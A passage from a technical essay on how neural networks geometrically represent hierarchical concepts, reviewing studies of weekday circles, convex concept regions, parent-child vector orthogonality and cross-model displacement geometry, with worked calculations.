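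They then fitted the circle to the five directions in which the activations varied most, and changed a day's position on it. For example, they replaced Monday's position with Thursday's and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model computes its answer from the circle, the answer should change as if the question had been about Thursday. In the early layers, the replacement shifted the models' preferences almost as much as replacing the entire activation at that word. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

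Finally, they moved the activation to points on and off the circle in Mistral, using 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. The second part of the hypothesis can still hold, because the circle lies in a plane and the model can add that plane's contribution to everything else. In the revised hypothesis, as stated by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, each feature has its own subspace, and the feature's direction within that subspace can vary with the input.

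### Averaging the days of the week

Put the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius one, about 51.4 degrees apart. Their average is the centre, because the seven vectors from the centre cancel out. Smaller groups of days have averages elsewhere:

| Parent | Distance of the average from the centre | Distance to its nearest child | Distance to its farthest child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend (Saturday, Sunday) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
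| Working day (Monday to Friday) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| Day of the week (all seven) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three averages lie between the children, as any average must. But every day is closer to its two neighbours, which are 0.87 away, than to the average of the week, which is 1 away. The same is true of cosine distance, no matter how large a component the seven days share outside the plane of the circle. For example, if that component also has length 1, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.81, while each day has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the average.

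Clustering these points from the bottom up would therefore start by merging neighbours, such as Monday with Tuesday. On a perfect circle all neighbouring pairs are equally close, so small irregularities would determine which pairs merge first. The resulting tree would have parents for arbitrary runs of consecutive days.

Engels and colleagues observed that the days of the week form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which moved the activation toward Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This suggested that the circle through the clusters could represent time continuously.

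*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle formed by the days. Within that plane, the time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the day by about as much as the times did. In prompts where the answer is an hour, such as when a train leaves, pushing the activation halfway toward the next day moved the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the early–late direction outside the plane moved it by one to two hours.

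The space between two days may instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that favour one of two days to varying degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the odds became more even, the activation moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than settling halfway between them. At even odds, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence gave one day as certain. The average activation over many such sentences can still lie between the two days if some activations line up with Monday and others with Tuesday.

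They also measured how strongly a small change to the activation at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, as expected if the model treats the days as separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that a model's output changed smoothly when they moved activations around the circle. Gupta and colleagues say this happens only when the intervention is close to the output. The sensitivity evidence is less direct than the evidence from the sentences, because part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names themselves. Days are also separate by nature, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

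In web page excerpts ending in the name of a day, activations for the same day were scattered widely, by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted the average of the seven. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius and revealed seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved the whole circle, including its centre. The average of the seven days therefore contains information about what the context contributes regardless of the day.

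The weekday results are stronger evidence against the coverage claim than against the averaging claim. A model can place "day of the week" at the centre even if no particular day falls there, and neither group of researchers measured that concept separately. The results do show that a point between two days need not be a meaningful mixture of them.

### Curves in more than two dimensions

The flat circle is a simplification, because when Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions, the loops also bent up and down through the third. In embeddings from one of OpenAI's text models, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year formed another. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a winding curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

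Modell and colleagues offer a theory of what distance means on such a curve. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine between the directions of nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are. It follows that the length of the curve between two embeddings is proportional to the distance between their values. For example, the curve from 1910 to 1930 is twice as long as the curve from 1910 to 1920. The straight-line distance isn't proportional in this way, because a straight line cuts across the bends.

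This suggests that averaging works well for narrow parents and badly for broad ones. On an idealised circle of dates with radius one, the average of all the dates in a month is 0.99 from the centre, so it is almost on the circle. The average for three months is 0.90 from the centre, for six months 0.64, and for the whole year zero. A test that used only parents with closely related children would miss the problem.

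### Where parallelograms and circles come from

Korchinski and colleagues trace both the parallelograms that analogies produce and the loops that dates produce to how often words occur near each other, as does a companion paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). Discrete attributes, such as gender, give parallelograms, and continuous ones, such as the time of year, give circles and other curves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to is-a hierarchies.

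The starting point is a table with one entry for each pair of words. It compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

Models like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithm of this ratio or a similar quantity, so patterns in the table also appear in the vectors.

In the discrete case, Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not. They assume that each attribute multiplies the ratio by its own factor, independently of the others. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the word vectors then take the form

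word = w₀ ± royal ± male ± …,

where w₀ is the same for all words and each attribute contributes one fixed vector, with a plus or a minus sign. "King" has the signs (+, +), "man" (−, +) and "woman" (−, −). King − man + woman has (+, −), which is "queen". Within the model, the parallelogram is exact. On text from Wikipedia, analogies came out more accurately with the logarithm than with the raw ratio, as the theory predicts.

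The model has no obvious place for a parent, because every word must have a sign for every attribute. "Monarch" is royal but leaves gender open. With a zero for gender, its vector would be w₀ + royal, halfway between "king" and "queen". But the way people use the word may not put it there. Suppose people use "monarch" half the time like "king" and half the time like "queen". If "beard" occurs near "king" at four times the chance rate and near "queen" at the chance rate, it occurs near "monarch" at 2.5 times the chance rate. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, while the average of the logarithms of 4 and 1 is 0.69. "Monarch" therefore has a larger dot product with "beard" than the midpoint does.

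With the raw ratio instead of its logarithm, "monarch" would be exactly at the midpoint. The logarithm makes the parallelograms exact, but it also moves a parent of this kind away from the average of its children. The shift is small when the children occur in similar contexts and grows as their contexts diverge.

For continuous attributes such as time of year, Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are on that attribute. January and March, for instance, would have the same ratio as June and August. In a table of these ratios for every pair of months, each row is then the previous row shifted by one month, and a table with this structure always breaks down into sine and cosine waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle per year, and its sine and cosine parts give each month two coordinates that place the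 twelve months on a circle.

Faster waves add coordinates, which bend the circle into other dimensions, as in Modell and colleagues' plots. How much it bends depends on how quickly the ratio falls with distance. If the ratio falls exponentially, by a factor of e over half the year, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. Years of history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. These predictions match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The months keep their shape even when one deletes every sentence that mentions two of them, because many other words also vary with the season and carry the same information.

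The theory describes the months relative to their average, so it doesn't locate the word "month". But if "month" occurs about equally often, relative to chance, with each of the twelve names, its vector has the same dot product with all of them, which makes it perpendicular to every difference between two months. The average of the twelve is also perpendicular to these differences. In the plane of the circle, "month" is therefore at the centre, as the averaging claim implies. In directions outside the months' own subspace, it can be any distance from the average, depending on which other words it occurs with.

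## Whether the space between two examples belongs to the concept

The coverage claim, that the area between a parent's children belongs to the parent, resembles an older thesis about human concepts. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent objects as points in a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are qualities such as weight, temperature or pitch. In his account, concepts are regions of this space and natural concepts are convex, so if two animals are cats, any animal on the straight line between them is a cat too.

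Natural concepts are, roughly, those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction. "Cat" is a natural concept, but "cat or teaspoon" is not. It is less clear whether broad concepts like "vehicle" are natural, so we can't tell from the thesis whether they are convex.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) explains that someone who knows a few members of a convex concept can extend it to everything between them. This makes it easier to learn from few examples and to agree on what a word means.

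### Nearest prototypes

One way to get convex regions is to give each concept a prototype and assign every point to the nearest one. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖².

Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖x‖² leaves

2(q − p) · x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

The left side is a weighted sum of x's coordinates, so the boundary between the two prototypes is flat. The cell of p is the set of points on p's side of every such boundary. If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is the line segment between them, which makes the cell convex.

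The same holds for cosine distance. With p and q rescaled to length one, x is closer to p if (p − q) · x > 0, so the boundary between them is flat and passes through the origin. CLIP's zero-shot classes are therefore convex regions of its embedding space no matter what the model has learned, and would be convex even if random vectors replaced the class names' embeddings.

This result requires measuring distance in the same way for every concept. *Learning Conceptual Space Representations of Interrelated Concepts* (Bouraoui and Schockaert, 2018) instead represents each concept by a bell curve with its own centre and width in each dimension. Each curve has convex contours, but dividing the space between curves of different widths can give non-convex regions. As a simplified example, suppose "boat" is centred at 0 on a line with a width of 3, "jet ski" is centred at 1 with a width of 0.5, and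 each point is assigned to the concept that is fewest widths away. The points from about 0.86 to 1.2 are assigned to "jet ski", and all the points on both sides are assigned to "boat", so a point at 1 lies between two examples of "boat" but is not one itself.

### When a linear classifier can read the parent

Suppose a linear classifier identifies vehicles by computing a score, s(x) = w · x + b, and checking whether it is positive. The points with positive scores form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a point between "truck" and "boat", the score is

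s((1 − t) · truck + t · boat) = (1 − t) · s(truck) + t · s(boat).

If "truck" scores 2 and "boat" scores 1, a point a quarter of the way from "truck" to "boat" scores 1.75. An average of positive numbers with nonnegative weights is positive, so the classifier labels every point between the two as a vehicle. The same is true of every point in the convex hull of any number of children, or in the hull of their individual examples.

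It follows that a single non-member lying between two members rules out a perfect linear classifier. The non-member's score would be an average of two positive scores, so the classifier would accept it. A related argument applies to concepts that cut across attributes. Suppose colour and shape vectors simply add up, and consider the concept "red sphere or blue cube". The two members sum to

(red + sphere) + (blue + cube),

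and so do the red cube and the blue sphere, which are not members. The scores of the two non-members therefore have the same total as the scores of the two members. If both members score above zero, at least one non-member must as well, so no linear classifier gets all four right. "Red sphere or blue cube" isn't a natural concept, so this is consistent with Gärdenfors's thesis.

With real images, an exact counterexample is hard to find. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 513 points in any way, provided they don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions, and none of those points lies between any of the others. A classifier that perfectly separates a few hundred training images is therefore weak evidence that the parent covers the space between them. Accuracy on new images is better evidence, though it measures the classifier only at points where images fall.

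### When the parent is the union of its children

Because every truck and every boat is a vehicle, one could also define the region for "vehicle" as the union of the regions for "truck", "boat" and so on. A union of convex regions need not be convex.

If "truck" is at (0, 0) on the cork board, "boat" is at (6, 0) and "horse" is at (3, 5), and each image belongs to the nearest of the three, then all three regions are convex. Every point on the line between "truck" and "boat" belongs to one of those two. An image at (0, 3) is nearest to "truck", and another at (6, 3) is nearest to "boat". Their midpoint, (3, 3), is 2 away from "horse" and about 4.2 away from each vehicle, so it belongs to "horse" even though it lies between two vehicle images.

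Tree traversal can give a different answer for the same point. Suppose the only other animal is "bird" at (3, 11), so the averaged parents are "vehicle" at (3, 0) and "animal" at (3, 8). The midpoint is 3 away from "vehicle" and 5 away from "animal", so traversal assigns it to "vehicle". Schwalbe and colleagues compare each image with a parent vector first, which makes the parent's region a half-space. Classifying by the nearest leaf and then looking up its parent makes that region a union of the leaves' regions. The coverage claim can therefore be true for one method and false for the other, even with the same embeddings.

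The intersection of convex regions is always convex, so combining concepts into a more specific one preserves convexity. For example, if "red" and "sphere" are convex, "red sphere" is too. Pooling concepts into a more general one takes their union, which may not be convex.

A class can occupy a more complicated region in earlier layers than in the last layer, because the rest of the network still transforms the earlier layers' output. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of networks that replace negative numbers with zero at each step, describes the region of inputs for a class as a union of flat-sided pieces, which can be disconnected. Makhoul and colleagues showed in 1989 that two layers are enough to produce disconnected regions, and later work showed that at least one layer must be wider than the input. A network can therefore recognise vehicles even if trucks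 and boats occupy separate regions of the input space with other things between them.

### Convexity in trained networks

Tětková and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to having convex regions. To score Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations at a given layer, and ran the rest of the network on each point. The score is the share of these points that the network still assigns to the class.

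Graph convexity replaces the straight line with a path through real data. Tětková and colleagues linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of inputs between the two ends of the path that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

A parent concept could score high on the Euclidean measure and low on the graph measure. Suppose trucks and boats form two clusters with empty space between them, and a flat boundary separates both from the animals. Every straight line from a truck to a boat stays on the vehicle side, so the Euclidean score is perfect. But the graph score is low if the only chain of neighbours from trucks to boats runs through the horses, or if there is no chain.

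The experiments covered five kinds of data. For each, Tětková and colleagues started with a network trained without class labels, then either trained only a linear classifier on its last layer or fine-tuned most or all of the network on the classes. They assigned the labels at random to get a baseline for graph convexity.

| Data | Network | Classes | Graph convexity with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
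| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Movement, from wrist sensors | Network pretrained on UK Biobank data | 4 | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% |
| Blood cell images | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% |

The real classes scored well above these baselines, and fine-tuning generally raised their scores. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after it. For movement, Euclidean convexity was already about 80% after the first block of layers in the pretrained network. For newsgroup posts, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the pretrained network, while graph convexity hardly changed.

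Euclidean convexity in the last layer had to be 100%, because Tětková and colleagues used the model's own predictions as the class labels, and they prove that a linear classifier always divides the last layer into convex regions. The proof applies the half-space argument to every pair of classes. The regions are convex even when the classifier is often wrong. Before fine-tuning, it was right about 72% of the time on movement and 47% of the time on photographs. The Euclidean scores in earlier layers and the graph scores in all layers are more informative.

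Most of the classes were specific kinds, such as single digits or types of blood cell. The movement classes are the closest to parent concepts, because "sleeping", "sedentary behaviour" and two levels of physical activity each combine some of 213 more specific labels. Their graph scores stayed below 100% in the last layer even after fine-tuning, and Tětková and colleagues suggest that the regions may contain several disconnected parts. But because the classifier learned the four broad classes directly, the experiment doesn't show whether the space between specific activities would belong to the broader class in a network that had learned only those activities.

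Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity predicts learning. Classes whose regions were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning that the model found a larger share of their members. The correlations were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, or only about 5% to 6% of the variation, though the paper calls the association strong. The figures appear to pool all five domains. If so, they mostly reflect results for photographs, since 1,000 of the 1,042 classes come from ImageNet.

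*Nature Communications* published a later version of this work in 2025. In *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, says that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn." The scores in earlier layers give this some support, but convexity in the last layer comes from the form of the classifier. A follow-up, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the models match human behavioural data.

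### Halfway between apples and bananas

Testing the points between two words' input embeddings in a language model gives a result that doesn't follow from a flat boundary, because the later layers can respond to those embeddings in complicated ways. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one input embedding with a weighted average of "apples" and "bananas" and gradually shifted the weight from one to the other. They asked six models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families questions about the result.

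When asked whether the thing was red, Llama 3 moved smoothly from "yes" at the apple end to "no" at the banana end, but when asked whether it was a fruit, the model answered "yes" all the way along. The pattern was the same between "cats" and "dogs", where the mixture was an animal throughout but whether it meowed depended on its position. In these examples, the points between two kinds keep the category that the kinds share, as the coverage claim predicts, while the properties specific to each kind change.

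When asked for the most common colour of a mixture of "apples" and "bananas", Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green" around the midpoint between the two. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But the models could also answer "green" simply because apples and unripe bananas can both be green. Suppose a model gives "apples" a 60% chance of red and 35% of green, and "bananas" a 60% chance of yellow and 35% of green. Averaging the two gives 30% for red, 30% for yellow and 35% for green, so "green" would be the most likely answer even if the model represented no intermediate fruit.

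The midpoint also doesn't seem to be the embedding of "fruit". When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the word, the only likely outputs were related to "apples" and "bananas". If "related to" means only those two words and pieces of them, the models treated the midpoint as a fruit but didn't read it as the word "fruit".

The evidence for coverage consists of a few examples. Marro and colleagues built a larger set of 50 pairs, with questions about properties that both members share, that only one has, or that neither has. But they used it to measure how abruptly the answers change, not whether the shared properties hold between the two members. A useful control would be to ask whether a mixture of "apples" and "hammers" is a fruit, to test whether the models simply tend to answer "yes" to unfamiliar inputs. The days of the week also suggest caution about generalising from apples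 and bananas, because the points between two days didn't stand for times between them.

### Mixtures of archetypes

A recent hypothesis about vision models would make coverage part of how they represent images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The model divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. Fel and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis and trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 vectors. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the tokens, using at most eight of these vectors per token.

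Some of their results didn't fit a picture of many nearly independent directions. The dictionary vectors were more similar to each other than that picture implies, and the tokens within an image formed a connected, low-dimensional set even after the researchers removed information about position. They propose instead that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few typical examples, or archetypes. The token for a patch of a brown rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animals (mostly "rabbit"), a mixture of colours (mostly "brown") and a mixture of textures (mostly "fluffy").

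On this view, "animal" corresponds to the convex hull of the animal archetypes. A token lies in the Minkowski sum of several such hulls, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each hull. This set is convex too. For example, the midpoint between a brown rabbit and a white dog is

½(rabbit + brown) + ½(dog + white) = ½(rabbit + dog) + ½(brown + white).

The first part of the result is still a mixture of animals and the second is still a mixture of colours. Fel and colleagues call the proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

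Their main theoretical argument comes from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The model then adds the heads' outputs, which gives a sum of convex mixtures. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it. The vectors that a head averages depend on the image, so attention alone doesn't provide a fixed "rabbit" or "dog" archetype for all images. The network also adds the token's previous vector and applies non-linear functions, either of which can move the token out of the sum of hulls.

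Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives a parent only a region, not a specific point. The hull contains both the average of the animal archetypes and a point right next to "rabbit", and the hypothesis gives no reason to choose either as the embedding of "animal".

Fel and colleagues also found pairs of dictionary vectors that point in nearly opposite directions and seem to represent the two ends of one scale. They warn that methods based on cosine similarity may treat such pairs as unrelated. This is a problem for inferring hierarchies from similarities. "Light" and "dark" are both levels of brightness, but if their vectors were exact opposites, their cosine distance would be 2, the largest possible, and their average would be zero, which has no direction.

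### Being classified as the parent

A point can be in a parent's region but far from the parent's embedding. On the cork board, with "truck" at (0, 0), "boat" at (6, 0), "car" at (0, 3) and "furniture" at (3, 20), a linear classifier could identify vehicles by checking whether the second coordinate is below 10. It would accept the average of the three vehicles, (2, 1), and every other point between them, but also (500, −500). The region it accepts is a half-space, which extends without limit and has no centre, so the classifier's success is no evidence that "vehicle" is at (2, 1).

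Bouraoui and Schockaert learn concepts from text with a model that places each child inside its parent's region but doesn't require the parent's centre to be the average of its children's centres. If an ontology (a formal list of concepts and their relations) states that every A is a C, the model treats the centre of A as a plausible instance of C. For example, the centre of "train station" should fall where buildings are likely. A concept's name can also have a different vector from the centre of its instances, and the model assumes only that this difference is similar among siblings.

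*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a linear classifier and the average of the children's vectors as separate methods, using them as two baselines for its own way of finding hierarchies inside language models. The classifier can succeed wherever a flat boundary separates a parent's members from everything else, even if the average of the children's vectors does not represent the parent.

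## The parent as what its children share

Research on language models suggests that the vector for "vehicle" could be the part that the vectors for "truck" and "boat" have in common, rather than their average. Each child's vector would then be the parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset that represents what distinguishes the child from other vehicles.

In three dimensions, for example, "vehicle" could be (1, 0, 0), "truck" (1, 1, 0) and "boat" (1, 0, 1). The first coordinate is 1 for every vehicle, and the other two indicate its kind. The midpoint of "truck" and "boat" is (1, ½, ½), which is 0.71 away from "vehicle" but has a cosine of 0.82 with it. If "boat" were at (1, −1, 0) instead, their offsets from "vehicle" would cancel out and the midpoint would be exactly at "vehicle".

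### What steering requires of a concept vector

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) derived this picture from a requirement on how a model should respond when someone edits its activations. To predict the next word, a language model converts the text so far into a vector l. It also has a fixed vector g(y), called an unembedding, for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(l · g(y)), so adding a vector v to l adds v · g(y) to the exponent for y.

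Adding a vector v for "animal" to l should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. After "I have a", it should raise the probabilities of "dog" and "tiger" relative to "car" and "flower", but leave the ratio of "dog" to "tiger" unchanged. That ratio is exp(l · (g(dog) − g(tiger))), so v must have the same dot product with both words. By the same argument, v has the same dot product with every animal word, and a different value shared by all other words. A suitable choice of origin makes this second value zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of v so that its dot product with every animal word equals its squared length.

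The right angle follows from this. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that the vector for "mammal" is an average of mammal words. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so its dot product with "animal" is ‖animal‖², and the average has the same dot product. Therefore

animal · (mammal − animal) = ‖animal‖² − ‖animal‖² = 0.

Park and colleagues prove this from the steering requirement, along with three related results:

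- "Animal" is perpendicular to the difference between two kinds of animal, such as bird − mammal.
- The difference between two parents, such as plant − animal, is also perpendicular to bird − mammal.
- Successive offsets, such as mammal − animal and dog − mammal, are perpendicular to each other.

All animal words lie on a flat sheet perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and "animal" is the point on the sheet closest to the origin. Any average of animal words is also on the sheet. As with any linear classifier, this supports the coverage claim but does not settle the averaging claim, because the animal words can cluster anywhere on the sheet.

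Right angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. If one doubles the second coordinate of every unembedding and halves the second coordinate of l, the model's predictions stay the same, but the angle between unembeddings at (1, 0) and (1, 1) grows from 45 to 63 degrees. Park and colleagues therefore use a "causal inner product". In practice, they subtract the average unembedding and rescale the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in all directions (whitening). In the new coordinates, a concept should have the same direction whether one derives it from words ("queen" minus "king") or from contexts ("She is the" minus "He is the"). The choice of coordinates affects whether a parent is perpendicular to its children's offsets, but not whether it is exactly their average, because a midpoint stays a midpoint under any such rescaling.

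Park and colleagues take the convex hull of the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, which gives a flat-sided shape called a polytope. In an earlier version of the paper, they proved the stronger claim that the vectors form a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can produce every possible split of probability among the alternatives. Neither version requires the vector for the parent, "animal", to lie inside the shape.

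### When the offsets cancel

Let p be the parent's vector and δ₁, …, δₖ the offsets of its k children, all of length r and perpendicular to p. The children's average is

p + (δ₁ + … + δₖ) / k.

If the offsets sum to zero, the average is exactly p, and the squared length of the sum is also zero. That squared length is the sum of k terms equal to r² and k(k − 1) dot products between different offsets, so the average cosine between two offsets must be −1/(k − 1). With two children, the offsets must point in opposite directions, but with ten, an average cosine of about −0.11 is enough.

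If the offsets are perpendicular to each other instead, the parent lies outside the convex hull. A point in the hull with weights w₁, …, wₖ is r√(w₁² + … + wₖ²) from p. This distance is smallest when the weights are equal, so the closest point is the children's average, which is r/√k away. The last two columns of the table give this distance and the cosine between the parent and the average, assuming the parent's vector is as long as the offsets.

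| Children | Average cosine between offsets, if they cancel | Distance from parent to hull, if offsets are perpendicular | Cosine of parent with children's average, if offsets are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 r | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.71 r | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.50 r | 0.89 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.32 r | 0.95 |

With many children, the two arrangements are hard to tell apart. The average of ten children has a cosine of 0.95 with the parent if their offsets are perpendicular, and 1 if the offsets cancel. Either way, averaging the children gives an approximate direction for "vehicle". The difference is largest with two children, and every parent in Schwalbe and colleagues' binary trees has two.

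A tree that leaves out some children has a similar problem. Suppose "vehicle" has ten kinds whose offsets cancel exactly, but the dataset contains only two of them. Their average has a cosine of 0.83 with "vehicle", barely higher than if the offsets were perpendicular.

### Estimating vectors for WordNet concepts

To test the theory, Park and colleagues needed a vector for each concept. They gathered the words for the concept and for everything below it in WordNet, so the set for "animal" includes "dog" and "tiger". They then looked for the direction along which these words score high on average but differ little from each other. If μ is the mean of the words' whitened unembeddings and Σ their covariance (a table of how the coordinates vary together), this direction u maximises

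(u · μ)² / (u · Σu).

The concept's vector is the part of μ that lies along this direction. If the words varied equally in all directions, the vector would be μ, their average. Many concepts have far fewer words than the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B's embeddings, which makes the estimate of the covariance Σ unreliable, so the method pulls it toward a simpler one.

Park and colleagues did this for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma in the first version of the paper, and added LLaMA-3 in the published version. Across the hierarchy, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. The cosines between concept vectors also reflected the concepts' distances in WordNet.

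Other work on language models suggests that shared properties are a better guide to is-a relations than averages. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates directions for attributes and infers that one concept is a kind of another if it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. In every domain tested, this method recovered WordNet's is-a relations better than one based on centroids. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, reached 77.1 for LLaMA on animals and 75.6 for Gemma on food. These scores don't show how far the centroid is from the parent, because a method can identify dogs as mammals without locating a point for "mammal".

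### Random words pass the same test

Park and colleagues' test has the same circularity problem as tests that average the children to get the parent, because the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same right angles and simplices in groups of random words and in untrained embeddings as in real categories. They call both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

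This objection is correct for simplices, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a common plane, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. The published version defines a model's representation of a set of alternatives as a polytope, so the polytope's existence isn't a finding either.

Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so "animal" would be almost perpendicular to bird − mammal even if all three vectors were random. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a child's offset from its parent, such as mammal − animal. If "animal" and "mammal" were unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, this offset would have a cosine of −0.71 with "animal", because subtracting "animal" gives the offset a large negative component along it.

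Random words give a right angle only if the parent's set contains the child's. Park, replying to the criticism, gives the example of a "child" {dog, sandwich, running} and a "parent" {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. If the six words are perpendicular vectors of length one and each set is represented by its average, the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both 1/6, so the offset between them is exactly perpendicular to the parent. The child and parent have a cosine of 0.71, though they share no concept.

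Park accepts that including the child's words in the parent's set produces orthogonality. To test whether meaning also contributes, he and his colleagues split the words they used to estimate each vector, so that the child's set was no longer part of the parent's. The vectors stayed orthogonal with the real unembeddings, but not with shuffled ones, which assign each word the vector of some other word.

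This is a good reply. If the parent's vector in the six-word example came from six words outside the child's set, the cosine between the offset and the parent would be −0.58. It would return to zero only if animal words outside the sample projected onto the "animal" vector as strongly as those inside it, which requires that animal words really have something in common.

The result is more convincing the better the split separates the two sets. In the procedure Nava and Wyart describe, which they took from Park and colleagues, each concept gets its own random 70% of its words, so a parent and child still share many of them. Accounting only for this overlap, I calculate that averages of random perpendicular vectors would have an expected cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and −0.10 if it has a tenth.

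 Small negative values like these are easy to mistake for right angles, so the comparison with shuffled words is essential.

### The same pattern in vision models

Park and colleagues studied the output vectors of language models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in the internal layers of 25 vision transformers (including CLIP) and 19 language models. They represented each class in the image collection ImageNet-22K by the centroid of its members, took the is-a relations from WordNet and whitened the vectors. They then repeated the measurements with a random, unrelated concept in place of the parent.

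| Average cosine | With the parent | With a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and reference concept | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Child's offset and reference concept | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Child's offset and sibling's offset | −0.30 | 0.73 |

Taken at face value, these figures favour the averaging claim. If a child's offset is perpendicular to the parent's vector, a parent–child cosine of 0.72 makes the offset 0.96 times as long as that vector. Offsets with a cosine of −0.30 between them partly cancel when the children are averaged. If the offsets are equally long, the average of four children would have a cosine of 0.99 with the parent, and the average of two would have a cosine of 0.87.

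But the figures could also come from how Shang and colleagues built the parent vectors. They describe a concept's vector as the centroid of its members, but don't specify whether the members of "mammal" include those of "dog". If "mammal" is the average of its children, the children's offsets from it always cancel. If a parent is the average of four vectors of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.36 to the others, the three rows of the table would be 0.72, 0.00 and −0.33, almost exactly the reported values. If "mammal" instead has its own images, the reported values are evidence that a parent lies near the middle of its children.

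The random concept doesn't resolve this, for the same reason the random pairings didn't in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give the same cosine of −0.71 in this comparison.

This problem affects the paper's main result less. Shang and colleagues used one set of concepts to rotate one model's space to match another's, then tested the match on other concepts. The direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. For untrained networks, the corresponding figure for individual inputs was close to zero. The differences between concepts therefore reflect something that separately trained models all learn. This makes it more plausible that offsets carry meaning, but it doesn't show where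 the parent lies.

### Right angles from word statistics

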